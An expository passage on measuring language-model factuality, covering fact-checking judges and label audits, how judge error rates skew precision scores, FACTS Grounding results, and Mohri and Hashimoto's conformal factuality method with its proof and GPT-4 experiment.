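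Other tests confirm the weakness in reasoning. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on CoverBench and Hover, two datasets in which a judge must combine several facts or read complex formats such as financial tables. MiniCheck scored 59.3 out of 100 on CoverBench and 74.9 on Hover, while OpenAI's o1, given nine worked examples, scored 75.1 and 85.3. Training can close part of this gap. When Seo and colleagues added 25,200 synthetic examples that needed several steps of reasoning to the training data of another small judge, its score rose from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover.

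### When the human labels are wrong or debatable

All these comparisons treat the human labels as correct. To test that assumption, Seo and colleagues had four large models judge 1,749 claims sampled from 14 datasets, 11 of which make up LLM-AggreFact. In 344 cases, a model's verdict differed from the human label and three automated reviewers found its reasoning sound. Two researchers then examined each case, at about four minutes apiece. The original label was wrong in 117 cases and debatable in 159. The model was mistaken in the other 68.

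The two people examining each case initially agreed only 52.4% of the time. FActScore's annotators agreed far more often, but they were judging ordinary biographies, whereas these cases were chosen because they were contested. More careful annotators would not remove all such disagreement, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019).

Seo and colleagues sorted the debatable cases by cause:

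| Source of ambiguity | Share | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37.7% | The claim gives a person's full name, but the document gives only part of it |
| Language | 29.6% | A key phrase has more than one reasonable meaning |
| Background knowledge | 20.1% | The reader must know that H₂O is water |
| Numbers | 10.1% | The document has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

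One claim about football was supported only for readers who knew that "United" and "Red Devils" both meant Manchester United. The 2005 definition of entailment left this problem of "common background knowledge" unresolved.

After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the debatable claims, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine judges. This drop may overstate its weakness. The audit could only find errors in labels that large models had disputed, so its corrections probably favoured similar models. About 16% of the labels in the sample were wrong or debatable, but this share does not apply to the original datasets as a whole, because the researchers had balanced the sample and used a model to discard about 42% of the original claims as too unclear to check.

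The audit casts doubt on small differences between the leading judges. It reduced the number of claims labelled unsupported from 50 to 29 in its sample from ExpertQA, one of the LLM-AggreFact datasets. GPT-4 and MiniCheck both scored about 59 on this dataset in 2024, and the leading judges of November 2026 still score no higher than 61. Bad labels probably account for part of that plateau. GauntletScore has its largest lead on AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries with only 57 unsupported claims. In Seo and colleagues' sample from that dataset, the audit reduced the number of claims labelled unsupported from 47 to 21.

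### How a judge's errors change a precision score

Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can give the same model very different scores. Suppose that the reference really supports a share p of a model's claims. The judge accepts a share a of the supported claims and rejects a share r of the unsupported ones. The precision it reports is

measured precision = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

The first term counts supported claims that the judge accepts, and the second counts unsupported claims that it accepts. Hobbs and Hinson published both rates for the models inside GauntletScore. On their sample, a lenient model accepted 89.5% of supported claims and rejected 67.8% of unsupported ones, while a stricter model accepted 79.7% and rejected 79.5%. Their balanced accuracies were similar, at 78.7% and 79.6%.

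Take 100 claims, of which 80 are supported. The lenient judge accepts about 72 of the 80 and also 6 of the other 20, so it reports 78%. The strict judge accepts 64 and 4, and reports 68%. The same calculation for other values of p gives:

| True precision | Lenient judge reports | Strict judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55.1% | 44.2% |
| 60% | 66.6% | 56.0% |
| 80% | 78.0% | 67.9% |
| 95% | 86.6% | 76.7% |

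The lenient judge scores models too high when their true precision is below about 75%, where its two kinds of error cancel out, and too low when it is above. Both judges also shrink the differences between models. A 10-point increase in true precision raises the score by only 10 × (a + r − 1) points, which is just under 6 for either judge.

Lage and Ostermann found this pattern when they kept FActScore's claims fixed and changed only the judge. When Olmo replaced the human judges, InstructGPT's score rose from 42.5% to 67.1%, while PerplexityAI's rose only from 71.5% to 82.4%. The models kept the same order, as the formula predicts when a judge has similar error rates for all of them.

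If a and r are known, one can rearrange the formula to recover the true precision:

p = (measured precision − (1 − r)) ÷ (a + r − 1)

However, the rates vary greatly with the type of text. One of Hobbs and Hinson's models rejected only 36.8% of unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN, where summaries run to several sentences, but 75.1% in AggreFact-XSum, which has one-sentence summaries. It accepted 97.4% and 76.5% of the supported claims, respectively. At those rates, a summariser whose true precision was 80% would score about 91% on text like that in AggreFact-CNN and 66% on text like that in AggreFact-XSum. A correction is therefore reliable only if people have labelled a sample of the same kind of text.

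### FACTS Grounding

Such errors matter more when every claim in an answer must pass. If the lenient judge checked ten supported claims separately, and its errors were independent, it would accept all ten only about a third of the time.

FACTS Grounding, a test from Google, avoids such a chain of verdicts by asking its judges about the whole response. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), each prompt contains a request and a reference document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The judges first disqualify any response that does not fulfil the request, including near-empty ones. A remaining response counts as accurate only if the document fully supports it.

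The test has 1,719 examples, about half of them private, from fields such as medicine, law and finance. A typical prompt supplies a study of pregnancy after 40 and asks for a summary of three kinds of complications. The original version combined verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to limit the bias of any one judge. An early leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field.

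*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts but updated the judges. In its December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and o3 scored 36.2%. Because the judges changed, the drop from 83.6% to 74.2% does not show that models got worse.

Within the new results, which share the same judges, newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1, with 50.0%, scored far below GPT-5. The pattern is similar on a separate summarisation test run by the company Vectara. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 12.1% on this test, compared with 7.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the two tests rank some models differently. GPT-4.1 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro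 on Vectara's test, with a rate of 5.6%, but scored 45.6% on FACTS Grounding, almost 29 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

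## Conformal factuality: an answer as the set of statements that entail it

FActScore and FACTS Grounding measure how well a reference supports a model's answers, but they don't change the answers. Before the user sees an answer, Mohri and Hashimoto's method makes it vaguer or shorter until they can guarantee, with a probability the user picks, that the reference entails all of it. They call this *conformal factuality*, after conformal prediction, a statistical technique that puts error bounds on the output of any model. To apply that technique to free text, they had to treat an answer in a new way, as a set of statements.

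### Correctness as coverage

Conformal prediction normally returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Given a blurry photo of an animal, a classifier might return three species, with a guarantee that such sets contain the right label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee, called *coverage*, is hard to achieve for free text, because a program would have to score every possible text, and the resulting set would be too large to use. Some methods still return explicit lists of candidate answers, but Mohri and Hashimoto define a set whose members don't have to be listed.

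The *entailment set* of an answer y is

E(y) = {y′ : y′ ⇒ y}

or, in words, every statement from which y follows. The entailment set of "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" contains that sentence, "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky", and any longer text that asserts either of them, up to a whole encyclopedia. It does not contain "Lincoln was born in the United States", which leaves the state open.

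The reference y* is therefore in E(y) exactly when y* ⇒ y. This means that the answer being correct and the set containing the reference are the same event, so a method that guarantees one with probability 1 − α also guarantees the other. The user reads only y, which is ordinary text. However many statements the set contains, checking whether the reference is among them only requires judging whether the reference entails y.

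The closest precedent Mohri and Hashimoto cite is classification with hierarchical labels. A classifier that can't determine a dog's breed can return "dog", which stands for every breed. Similarly, a sentence can stand for every statement that entails it, and no one has to define the hierarchy in advance.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates the definition, representing the truth as a set of claims instead of Mohri and Hashimoto's single statement y*. An answer is correct if the claims together imply it. This changes only the notation, but it shows more clearly that several facts can jointly support an answer.

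### Lincoln's birthplace in four steps

Mohri and Hashimoto illustrate the idea with the question of where Lincoln was born. The reference answer is "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". Suppose a model answers "Louisville, Kentucky", which has the right state but the wrong town, and a program then produces increasingly vague versions of that answer.

| Step | Answer | Its entailment set | Contains the reference? |
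|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Born in Louisville, Kentucky | Statements that place the birth in Louisville | No |
| 2 | Born in Kentucky | Statements that place it anywhere in Kentucky | Yes |
| 3 | Born in the United States | Statements that place it anywhere in the country | Yes |
| 4 | No claim | Every statement | Yes |

Each set contains the one above it. In general, if y ⇒ z, then E(y) is a subset of E(z), because whatever entails y also entails z. An ordinary conformal method handles uncertainty by adding labels to a list, while this one uses less specific words. Step 2 is the first safe step because its set is the first to include the reference. Step 3 is just as correct but omits information unnecessarily.

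The argument that these sets are nested assumes that entailments chain, which is true of strict entailment but may not be true of looser kinds. Suppose a judge accepts any inference that is at least 90% likely. It could accept the steps from y′ to y and from y to z, yet reject the step from y′ to z, which might be only 81% likely. So answers that look progressively vaguer may not have nested sets under the judge being used.

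We can tell from the reference that the Lincoln answer should stop at step 2. For a new question, the system has no reference, so it needs another way to decide how far to back off.

### Split conformal prediction

To solve this, the user collects n questions for which people do have a reference, called a *calibration set*, works out how far the system had to back off on each one, and picks a level that was enough for most of them. A level that was enough for about 80% of these questions should also be enough for about 80% of new ones. Conformal prediction makes this rough expectation exact.

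The guarantee needs one assumption, *exchangeability*. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement, even though these aren't independent. If someone shuffles 26 questions, sets the last one aside, and ranks all 26 by difficulty, that question has an equal chance of landing in each of the 26 places. The guarantee relies only on this equal chance.

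"Split" means keeping the data used to build the system separate from the data used to set the level. Here the language model and the back-off procedure have to be final before calibration starts. If a developer tunes the procedure on the calibration questions, those questions will look easier than new ones, and a new question is no longer exchangeable with them. Exchangeability also fails if users start asking a different kind of question.

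### From scores to a threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto write F_t(x) for the answer to question x at threshold t, where a higher t means more backing off. At the highest threshold the answer must be empty, so that there is always somewhere safe to end up. The score of a calibration example is

r(x, y*) = the lowest t such that y* ∈ E(F_j(x)) for every j ≥ t

For the Lincoln question the score is 2. (The paper uses an infimum, since thresholds may lie on a continuous scale.)

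The condition "for every j ≥ t" handles chains in which an answer becomes correct and then false again. Suppose a model writes that George Harrison, born in 1944, released no solo album before November 1968. This is false because he was born in 1943. Deleting the birth year at step 2 makes the sentence true, but deleting the date at step 3 leaves "George Harrison released no solo album", which is false. Step 4 leaves only the empty answer, which is correct. The score is 4 rather than 2 because 4 is the first step from which every answer is correct.

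The threshold for new questions, q̂, is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest calibration score, where the brackets mean rounding up. The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new question along with the n calibration questions. With 25 calibration questions and a target error rate of 0.2, 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, so the system uses the 21st smallest score. A new question's score is equally likely to take any of the 26 places among all the scores, so the chance that it is no higher than q̂ is 21/26, or about 0.81. Taking 80% of 25 and using the 20th smallest score would give a chance of only 20/26, or about 0.77, which is below the target of 0.8.

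Suppose these 25 questions all ask for birthplaces, and the system backs off from town to state to country to no claim. The score is "town" for 14 questions, "state" for 5, "country" for 4 and "no claim" for 2, so the 21st smallest score is "country". Stopping at the state would have been right for only 19 of the 25 questions, or 76%. The system therefore names only the country for every new person, even when the model's answer for the town is correct.

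Backing off by a fixed number of steps is thus crude. Mohri and Hashimoto's version instead removes every claim in which the model's confidence falls below a threshold, so the same threshold can leave some answers intact and remove every claim from others.

A small calibration set also limits how strong a guarantee the user can choose. The theorem requires α to be at least 1/(n+1), which is about 0.04 for 25 questions. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 questions, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than that of any score in the calibration set.

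### The theorem and its proof

The main result is a lower bound. If the n calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, the back-off procedure ends in an empty answer, and α is at least 1/(n+1), then

P(y* ∈ E(F_q̂(x))) ≥ 1 − α

where x is the new question and y* is its reference.

For the proof, let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, so that q̂ is the k-th smallest calibration score. Every example has a score, because any reference entails the empty answer at the top of the scale. The same rule produces all n + 1 scores, so the scores are exchangeable just as the examples are. Assume for now that no two are equal. The new score, r_new, then has the same chance of taking each of the n + 1 ranks, and it is at most q̂ exactly when its rank is k or lower. Therefore

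P(r_new ≤ q̂) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α

because rounding up can only have made k larger. The last step goes from scores to answers. Every threshold above r_new is safe for the new question, so if r_new ≤ q̂, the reference entails the answer at q̂. The returned answer is therefore correct at least as often as r_new ≤ q̂, which completes the proof.

On a continuous scale, this argument has a small gap because the answer at exactly r_new may be wrong even though every answer above it is right. Assuming that no two scores are equal closes the gap, since r_new is then strictly below q̂. In practice, Mohri and Hashimoto break ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise.

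There is also an upper bound. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so k/(n+1) is below 1 − α + 1/(n+1), which is about 0.84 in the example with 25 questions. For this to limit how often answers are correct, the proof also needs the converse, that r_new is at most q̂ whenever the returned answer is correct. Nested sets ensure this, because with them, once an answer becomes safe, it stays safe.

Without nesting, the system can be right by luck even when q̂ is below a question's score. For example, if q̂ is 2, the Harrison question gets its true second sentence, although its score is 4. Such cases only add correct answers, so the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound may not. Getting more correct answers than requested does no harm, but it can be a sign that the system is backing off further than it needs to.

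The paper assumes distinct scores "without loss of generality". This is harmless for the lower bound once ties have been broken, but the upper bound depends on the assumption much more. A model that is right about everything has the lowest possible score on every question, so its answers are correct 100% of the time whatever α is. In the birthplace example, many questions also share a score, and as a result naming the country was right for 23 of the 25 calibration questions, or 92%, well above 84%.

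### What an 80% guarantee covers

The theorem assumes nothing about the language model's size, training or honesty, or about the quality of its confidence estimates. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but that the resulting sets are then useless. In conformal factuality, a useless set is a very large one, which corresponds to a very vague answer. A model that makes up nearly everything can still meet an 80% target, because the system will delete nearly everything the model writes.

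The 80% is also an average over questions. If four in five questions concern famous people and the rest concern obscure ones, a system that is always right about the famous people and always wrong about the obscure ones meets the target exactly. Angelopoulos and Bates note that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible in general. Users can get a guarantee for each group they name in advance by calibrating on each group separately, but every group then needs its own labelled examples.

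The guaranteed probability is also an average over calibration sets, which matters a lot when these are small. Some sets of 25 questions happen to be easy and produce a threshold that is too low. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the long-run success rate for a single fixed calibration set. For n = 25 and α = 0.2, it is Beta(21, 5) if the examples are independent, the scores are distinct and the prediction sets are nested. Its mean, 21/26, meets the 80% guarantee, but about 42% of calibration sets lead to a long-run rate below 80%, and about 9% to a rate below 70%.

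Mohri and Hashimoto also calibrated on 25 examples at a time and observed a standard deviation of about 9 points. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration examples enough for most purposes, which typically keeps the rate between 88% and 92% at α = 0.1. Someone who labels 25 answers and then uses the same threshold for a year has a weaker assurance than they might expect from the 80% figure.

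The guarantee applies to whole answers, so a biography with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim counts as a failure, even though its FActScore would be 95%. The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad a failure can be, because an answer with one wrong date counts the same toward the error rate as an answer that is entirely false.

### Any yes-or-no judge

Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee holds for any judge that always accepts the empty answer, because the proof uses only the judge's verdicts. It holds even if those verdicts are unrelated to the facts, so the guarantee alone doesn't show that answers are factual. If a judge accepts every answer, the system returns every answer unchanged, and 100% of them count as correct. If a judge rejects everything except the empty answer, the system returns nothing, and its success rate is also 100%.

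Real judges are less extreme, but their errors affect the guarantee in the same way. The lenient model that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted about 32% of unsupported claims. Suppose a user calibrates with a judge like this and gets answers that pass 80% of the time, that the judge never rejects a good answer, and that every bad answer contains exactly one unsupported claim. If c is the share of answers that are correct, then c + 0.32 × (1 − c) = 0.8, which makes c about 0.7. The judge accepts 80% of the answers, as guaranteed, but only about 70% are free of unsupported claims. Wrong rejections have the opposite effect, since they make the system delete claims that were fine.

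The condition on the empty answer rules out some judges that people use. A judge with FACTS Grounding's rule against near-empty responses would reject the empty answer at the end of the chain, so some questions would have no safe threshold and no score.

In practice, the "empty" answer still contains text. For one athlete, Mohri and Hashimoto's system removed every claim and returned a sentence expressing uncertainty and recommending a search engine. No encyclopedia entails that sentence, so treating it as correct is a convention, though a sensible one, because the sentence makes no claim about the athlete.

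### "All facts accessible via Google"

Mathematically, the reference y* can be as broad as everything a Google search can reach, the broadest option Mohri and Hashimoto suggest, because the proof doesn't depend on what y* contains. It can even be the same for every question, in which case only the questions have to be exchangeable.

The contents of this reference are harder to define. If it means everything that Google can find, it contains many contradictions, and contradictory statements strictly entail every statement, including that Lincoln was born in Louisville. Taking "facts" to mean only true statements avoids this problem, but then somebody has to decide which pages are true, which is most of what the reference was needed for.

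In practice, an annotator uses whatever they find and believe during a search, which depends on how hard they look. In Song and colleagues' study, search snippets alone left 42% of claims undecided. It also depends on when they search. If a search turns up different pages a year after calibration, new examples may no longer be exchangeable with the old ones, even if users ask the same kinds of question.

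Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's claims themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels in earlier studies. They marked each claim as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted factual and subjective claims as entailed. Counting unverifiable claims as failures is cautious, since some of them are presumably true. Counting subjective claims as entailed is harder to reconcile with the definition, because no collection of facts entails that a castle is beautiful. Their test is therefore closer to "this answer contains nothing that we found to be false or failed to verify" than to y* ⇒ y.

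That is still useful to guarantee, and is arguably what most users want. "All facts accessible via Google" makes more sense as a description of a procedure (search, then judge) than as a body of text. On that reading, the guarantee is clear as long as the same people follow the same procedure for calibration and any later checks.

### The objection that entailment admits too much

In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that redefining correctness as entailment weakens the link between the guarantee and true correctness, because entailment "may still admit incomplete or misleading responses". They cite Mohri and Hashimoto as an example.

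The objection that the definition is incomplete is clearly correct, because "Lincoln was born in the United States" passes, and so does an empty answer. The back-off procedure makes this problem worse than a fixed test would, since it pushes answers towards vagueness.

Answers can also mislead even when every word is true. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and added that it needed more information to pick one. After filtering, Mohri and Hashimoto's system returned only a short biography of the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. A reader who wanted the American football player would have no hint that there was more than one John Estes.

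Xu and colleagues propose a different guarantee. Their system, *conformal abstention*, never edits an answer. It either gives the model's answer whole or says "I don't know", depending on whether an uncertainty score is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the model answers at least a chosen share of questions, which they write as 1 − α, and then bound the probability that an answer is correct *given that the model answers*:

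P(correct | answers) ≥ (1 − β) ÷ (1 − α + 1/(n+1)) × c/n

Here c is how many of the n calibration questions the model got right, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that pass the threshold. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a threshold lets it answer about 51% of new questions while keeping at least 65% of its correct answers. The bound is then 0.65 ÷ 0.51 × 0.6, or about 76%.

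Leaving out the questions that the model declined is a real improvement for some purposes. Suppose a system declines half of all questions and is right on 75% of the rest. If empty answers count as correct, as they do for Mohri and Hashimoto, its success rate is 87.5%. A user who cares only about the answers they receive would rather know the 75%. (This was also the average that Xu and colleagues reached across six datasets.)

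The bound is less secure than it looks because Xu and colleagues set the probability of a correct answer equal to c/n, which is only an estimate from the calibration set. With 100 questions and a true rate of 60%, the estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and a calibration set with an unusually high share of correct answers inflates the bound. The proof of conformal factuality doesn't substitute an estimate for a true probability.

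Their "true correctness" also rests on a judgement of support. To label an answer, Xu and colleagues use a small model to rewrite both the answer and the ground truth as full statements, such as "The author of Pride and Prejudice is Jane Austen". A second model, HHEM-2.1-Open, compares the two statements, and the answer counts as correct if it scores above 0.8. If it scores lower, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each re-evaluate it, and it counts as correct if both classify it as correct.

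HHEM comes from the company Vectara, whose *Hallucination Detection Commercial vs Open Source* says that a score of 1 means that the first text, the premise, fully supports the response. Vectara's *Hallucination Evaluation Model*, which describes an earlier version, reports that its training began with data for determining textual entailment. In Vectara's example, "I visited Iowa" supports "I visited the United States", but not the reverse. If the ground truth is the premise, "born in Kentucky" should therefore pass when the ground truth is Hodgenville, Kentucky. The second check, by GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, covers only the answers that HHEM rejected, so it can restore a good answer but can't remove an incomplete or misleading one that passed.

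So the objection also applies to Xu and colleagues' own labels, though it is probably less serious there. Their datasets are mostly questions with a short known answer, and their system has no procedure for making answers vaguer.

Entailment by a reference can show that an answer doesn't claim more than the reference supports, and Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem guarantees no more than this. Requiring the answer to entail the reference as well would work for a question such as who wrote "Pride and Prejudice", but a biography checked against Wikipedia would then have to contain all of Wikipedia. Open-ended answers therefore need a separate criterion for what to include. Conformal methods can help with this too. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) applies them to keeping the important content in a summary.

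## Removing uncertain claims from GPT-4's answers

The coverage theorem holds for any way of backing off that ends in an empty answer. Mohri and Hashimoto chose to delete claims because they reasoned that a model is often confident about some parts of an answer and unsure about others. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, in the procedure and measured how much of each answer the procedure had to delete.

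### Split, score, filter, merge

GPT-4 first answers the question as usual. A second prompt tells it to break the answer into small, independent claims without adding any information. Each claim then gets a score, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true, and the system drops every claim that scores below a threshold t. Finally, GPT-4 writes up the surviving claims as a new answer. In symbols, the answer to question x at threshold t is

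F_t(x) = M({c ∈ S(L(x)) : s(c) ≥ t})

where L is the language model, S splits its answer into claims, s scores them and M merges the survivors.

A high enough threshold removes every claim, so the chain always ends in an empty answer, as the theorem requires. For biographies, the merging prompt tells GPT-4 to use only the facts supplied and, if there are none, to say that it doesn't know enough to respond fully.

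Deleting words from a true negative sentence can make it false, so deleting whole claims is safer. The filter either keeps a negative claim intact or drops it.

### One label per claim

To calibrate the system, someone has to find out which thresholds give a correct answer to each labelled question. The direct way would be to write out the merged answer at every threshold and judge each version separately. Mohri and Hashimoto avoid this by assuming that merging neither adds nor loses claims. The reference then entails the merged answer exactly when it entails every claim in it:

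y* ⇒ M({c₁, …, cₘ}) if and only if y* ⇒ cᵢ for every i

In terms of entailment sets, this is

E(M({c₁, …, cₘ})) = E(c₁) ∩ … ∩ E(cₘ)

For example, a text entails "Harrison was a Beatle who died in 2001" exactly when it entails both that he was a Beatle and that he died in 2001.

Five claims can form 31 non-empty answers, and the scores determine which of these the system might return. Under the assumption, labeling the five claims is enough to label all 31 answers, so the same five labels can be used with any scoring method. The assumption also makes the entailment sets nested, because removing a set from an intersection can never make the intersection smaller. The theorem's upper bound therefore also applies, as long as no two answers have the same score.

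*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* argues that the assumption is appropriate for biographies but not for mathematics, where a step may depend on another step that the filter removed.

### Finding the safe threshold

Suppose GPT-4 writes a short biography of Harrison that splits into five claims, two of them false.

| Claim | Confidence | Supported? | Supported share if the filter keeps this claim and those above it |
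|---|---|---|---|
| He was a musician | 0.9 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| He was the lead guitarist of the Beatles | 0.8 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| He died in 2002 | 0.6 | No | 2 of 3 |
| His first solo album was "Wonderwall Music" | 0.5 | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| That album came out in 1970 | 0.2 | No | 3 of 5 |

The answer is fully supported only if the filter stops after the second claim or earlier, so any threshold above 0.6 is safe. At exactly 0.6, the filter still keeps the wrong year of death. The biography's calibration score is therefore 0.6, the confidence of its most confident false claim. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* likewise describes the score as the highest rating given to any claim that the reference does not entail. If every claim is supported, the score is the lowest possible threshold.

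The album title is true, but the filter has to drop it because GPT-4 was more confident about the wrong year of death. The fifth claim has no effect on the score. An annotator working down the list could stop at the first false claim, after three checks instead of five, but labelling all five makes it possible to try other scoring methods later.

The threshold for a new question comes from the calibration set. At a threshold of 0.7, the Harrison biography would keep its first two claims and pass, but at 0.55 it would also keep the wrong year of death and fail.

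### Where the confidence comes from

Mohri and Hashimoto tried two scoring methods that could be used in practice. In *confidence scoring*, GPT-4 rates each claim from 0 to 1 as it splits the answer into claims. The prompt reserves 1 for obvious facts such as "The earth is round" and 0 for things that are very hard to know, such as the birthdays of people who aren't notable. The score therefore reflects how obscure a claim is as much as how likely it is to be true, so a correct but obscure birthday should get a low score.

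*Frequency scoring* has GPT-4 answer the same question five more times, with more randomness so that the answers differ. GPT-4 then marks whether each new answer supports a claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. A claim that recurs gets a high score, and confidence scores break ties. The method assumes that a model will tend to repeat facts it has learned but vary details it makes up. A mistake that the model makes every time will still score high, and a true detail that it mentions only once will score low. The method also requires six answers per question instead of one, plus the comparisons.

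For comparison, they also scored claims at random and by position, with earlier claims ranked higher. An "oracle" that gave supported claims 1 and all others 0 showed the best result any scoring method could achieve, but it can't be used in practice because it needs the labels. The guarantee holds for all these methods, but better scores let the system keep more true claims.

### The GPT-4 experiment

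In the winter of 2023–24, Mohri and Hashimoto ran the experiment on the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: FActScore's biographies, Natural Questions (queries people typed into Google) and MATH (mathematics problems). To measure how much the filter removed, they set the threshold for each answer using the other 49. With frequency scoring, the results were roughly as follows.

| Dataset | Fully correct before filtering | Fully correct after filtering | Claims removed |
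|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25% or 30% | 80% | About half |
| Natural Questions | 75–78% | About 15 points more | About a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | About 15 points more | About 10% |

The published paper gives two baselines for FActScore, 30% in the introduction and about 25% in the results. Mohri and Hashimoto's preprint has the same discrepancy. The difference amounts to two or three of the 50 biographies, which is less than the sampling error of about 12 points either way. The introduction also reports a bigger gain on MATH, from 75% to 95%. A stricter threshold may explain the bigger gain, but not the two FActScore baselines, because a baseline doesn't depend on the threshold.

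The paper's abstract says the method gives 80–90% correctness guarantees while keeping most of the original output. That is fair for Natural Questions and MATH but generous for biographies, where reaching 80% meant removing about half the claims.

| Subject | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, activist | Nationality, home region, years of birth and death | Exile, party membership, work as a historian |
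| Michael Valpy, journalist | Newspaper, books, teaching | Date and place of birth, three award nominations |
| Katsunosuke Hori, voice actor | Profession, work in anime and video games | Date and place of birth, every named role |
| Zelma Wilson, architect | Nationality and profession | Everything else |

The filter tended to remove names, dates and prizes but keep professions, so counting claims probably understates how much information it removed. Some of the surviving claims were trivial. One filtered answer begins "Donovan Mitchell, who is a person", because the splitter had turned an obvious presupposition into a separate claim. An answer with no claims left counts as correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the filter on newer models in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* and pointed out that this convention can inflate the success rate.

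In mathematics, the filter sometimes worked very well. In one problem, GPT-4 simplified 3(2T + G) + G to 6T + 3G instead of 6T + 4G. The filter kept only the steps before this error, leaving a correct but unfinished solution. It did worse on a problem that asked for the sum of all integers that meet two conditions. The correct integers are −8 and −7, but GPT-4 gave −7 and 7. The filter dropped that claim but kept the next one, that the sum of −7 and 7 is 0. This is true, but a reader would take 0 as the answer to the problem, when the correct answer is −15.

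The filter removed much more from some answers than from others. To even this out, Mohri and Hashimoto also tried replacing each claim's score with its rank within the answer, so that every answer lost a similar share of its claims. This reduced the variation but removed slightly more claims on average. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the filter but adjusts the threshold to each prompt.

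### Checking the guarantee on 1,000 random splits

To check the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto randomly split each set of 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, the share of fully correct test answers closely matched the target.

This is a useful check on the code, but it provides little evidence of whether the guarantee would hold in practice. Random splitting makes the two halves exchangeable, which is the only condition the theorem needs, so a large mismatch would have meant a bug. The 1,000 splits also reuse the same 50 answers, so they add no new evidence about GPT-4.

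The check also did not cover the merged text. An answer counted as correct if all its surviving claims had passed, so any error that GPT-4 introduced while merging them would have gone unnoticed. In one merged answer, GPT-4 described the "Fast & Furious" films as having a "star-studded cast", a phrase that does not appear in the original. That addition is harmless, but it shows that the intersection assumption was only approximately true even for simple lists.

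The standard deviation between single splits is about 9 points, close to what the theory predicts. With 25 answers in each half and no tied scores, the standard deviation should be about 11 points for a target of 80% and 7 points for a target of 90%.

Mohri and Hashimoto attribute the spread to the calibration set and expect it to shrink to zero as that set grows. However, some of it comes from testing on only 25 answers. For a target of 80%, the long-run success rate of a threshold set on 25 calibration answers should have a standard deviation of about 8 points, which is less than the observed spread.

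### Why so few biographies were fully correct

A baseline of 25% or 30% sounds terrible for GPT-4, but it doesn't mean that most of its claims were false, since one unsupported claim fails a whole biography. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being supported, and that errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are supported is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So a model with a precision of 95% would write a fully correct biography only 36% of the time. The same calculation for other lengths and levels of reliability gives:

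| Claims in the answer | Each claim 90% reliable | Each claim 95% reliable | Each claim 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 1% | 13% | 67% |

To get 80% of 20-claim biographies fully right without any filtering, a model would need each claim to be about 98.9% reliable.

Answer length probably also explains part of the gap between biographies and Natural Questions, where many answers are a single sentence with few claims that could be wrong.

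Treating errors as independent is a simplification. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also multiplies the probabilities of separate claims, but only as an idealised benchmark. Real errors tend to cluster, which leaves more answers fully correct for the same precision. In the extreme case, all the errors would fall in 5% of biographies that are entirely false, so 95% of biographies would be fully correct while precision stayed at 95%.

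The calculation also gives a rough estimate of how much the filter gained just by shortening answers. If 25% of biographies are fully correct and errors are independent, deleting a random half of each biography's claims would raise the fully correct share to √0.25, or 50%. The filter also deleted about half the claims, but reached 80%. On these assumptions, shortening accounts for about 25 of the 55 percentage points gained, and choosing which claims to delete accounts for the other 30. If errors cluster, random deletion helps less, so the choice of claims accounts for more of the gain.

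### Who decided what was true

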